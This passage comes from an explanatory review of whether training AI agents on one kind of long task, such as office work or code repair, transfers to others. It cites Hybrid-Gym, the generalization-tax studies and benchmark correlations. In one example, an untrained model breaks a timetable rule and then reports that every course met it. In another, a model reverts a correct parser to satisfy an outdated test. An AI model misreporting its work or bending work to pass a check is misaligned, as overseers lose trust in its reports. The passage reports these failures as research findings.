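They also didn't train a copy on an equal amount of software work. Surge's separate coding experiment can't serve as that comparison, because it started from a different and much stronger model. The office run therefore shows that training on office tasks can improve programming, but not that it does so better than training on repositories. It also doesn't show that training on repositories would have helped with office work.

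### What carries over?

Surge's explanation is that long tasks of any kind teach the same habits: setting the right intermediate goal, keeping track of findings, remembering the original requirements and checking the result. Its researchers compared the original and trained models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model had passed. One task required a student's timetable to contain only second-year courses. The original model rejected a first-year statistics course for this reason, later added it while repairing an overloaded semester, and then reported that every course met the rule.

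It made a similar mistake with a software parser that had to preserve certain line endings. The model wrote the parser correctly, then changed it back after running into an outdated test that checked for the old behaviour. In both tasks the trained model kept to the original requirement. The researchers chose these clear examples from among the new successes, where better habits were most likely to turn up. Their counts of test runs and repeated reading are stronger evidence because they cover all 731 repair tasks.

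In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer within programming, where it should be easiest. They trained a model on successful attempts at four artificial tasks, such as finding the function that matches a description in a repository with thousands of functions. None of the tasks involved fixing a reported bug or writing tests for a project, whereas SWE-Gym consists of successful repairs.

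| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym (491 attempts) | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Hybrid-Gym (4,470 attempts) | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

The model was worse at writing tests after practising repairs than before, so transfer can fail even between closely related programming jobs. Hybrid-Gym had nine times as many examples, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage. When Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 500 examples of each kind, finding functions helped it more than practising repairs did, both at repairs (12.8% against 10.6%) and at writing tests (3.0% against 0.7%). A plausible reason is that agents spend much of their time on any of these jobs searching the repository.

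Familiarity with the tools also matters. Xie and colleagues changed the function-finding task so that the model described its plan in a message instead of writing it into the file. The benefit for repairs fell sharply, apparently because its training no longer included editing files. They also trained a model on attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. The trained model produced only the reasoning and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the tool call that followed it, the same attempts became useful for training.

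Training on code may give a model some familiarity with the format of tool calls before it uses any tool. A tool call in JSON consists largely of braces, colons and quoted names, which are common in programs and rare in prose. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that, for this reason, small models with a lot of code in their pretraining are more likely to write well-formed calls. This transfer would be real but modest, since it could help an agent write a correct request for an invoice but not decide whether the client should pay it.

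Two other studies used simpler environments that didn't involve software. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. After training in a simulated online shop, a seven-billion-parameter model gained 57.9 points there and an average of 4.75 in the other four. Most of the other gains were similarly small, and some training made models worse in other environments. After training in BabyAI, a grid world, the same model's score in the shop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues link weak transfer to differences between environments in the knowledge needed and in what the agent sees and can do. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so a model that had learned to pick from a list might well have struggled in the shop.

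In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in one kind of environment usually made it worse in others. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model in a simulated shop, household or science laboratory, or in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Of the 18 scores they report for environments the model hadn't trained in, 16 fell. Training in Sokoban or the laboratory did the least harm, and training in the household did the most in the comparison that included all four. Realism doesn't explain this ranking, since the household is closer to the laboratory in realism than Sokoban is.

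Liu and colleagues found that the better environments gave the agent more to read at each step and required longer plans. They tested the effect of more reading by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the same tasks. Combined scores in the other environments were 5.7–42.5% higher than after training without the details. But in 14 of 15 cases the model still did worse than before training, so the details mostly made the decline smaller.

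The effect of length is harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of planning from the average number of steps, and counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, so a short task that the model couldn't do looked like a long one. Xie and colleagues compared the longest and shortest quarters of their successful attempts and found that the long ones were much better training for repairs. But a long attempt also contains more actions to learn from, and the comparison used only 50 easy repair tasks.

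If these explanations are roughly right, repositories could be good training material for reasons that have little to do with programming. They contain far more information than an agent needs, repairs take many steps, and tests reward an agent for checking its work. A well-designed set of office tasks can have all of these features, as Surge's did. To find out what code itself contributes, researchers would have to compare training on code with training on other work of similar length, richness and difficulty, using the same tools. None of these studies made that comparison.

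### Do correlated scores show a general ability?

Models that are good at fixing software tend to be good at other agent work. The table gives scores for six models that DeepSeek compared in late 2025. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming problems, while MCP-Universe and Tool-Decathlon (also called Toolathlon) test the use of many different tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | MCP-Universe | Tool-Decathlon |
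|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 64.0 | 46.5 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76.2 | 90.7 | 50.7 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 47.9 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1 | 83.3 | 45.9 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 82.6 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 69.4 | 83.0 | 29.4 | 16.0 |

Across these models, software repair scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with scores on each of the two tool-use tests, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only six models, the MCP-Universe figures are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.35 to 0.99.

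A general ability could produce this pattern. A model that can keep track of a goal for 100 steps should be better at both repairing a software project and reconciling accounts. But the pattern would also appear if richer labs bought more training of every kind. If one lab spends twice as much as another on both coding and office tasks, its model will probably lead on both, even if training on one doesn't help with the other.

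The correlation between the two coding tests is about −0.3, lower than either explanation would suggest if coding were a single skill. This is mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the six models at repairs and by far the worst at self-contained problems. In this small group, repairing a project seems to have more in common with using office tools than with solving a programming puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra is a more recent exception to the overall pattern, as it leads on GDPx despite being weak at software engineering.

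Correlations can't separate the two explanations, because every lab changes many things between one model and the next. Surge's results have the same problem on a smaller scale. Mehta and colleagues warn that their five outside benchmarks are correlated, so five improvements in one model are weaker evidence than five independent experiments.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to rely on training in one area to improve a model in others. For V3.2, it trained a specialist model for each of six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding as an agent and searching as an agent. It used the specialists to produce training data for the final model, then trained that model on the different kinds of task together, partly to keep it from getting worse at one while it learned another. A model built this way would score well on both coding and tool use even if neither kind of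 training had helped with the other.
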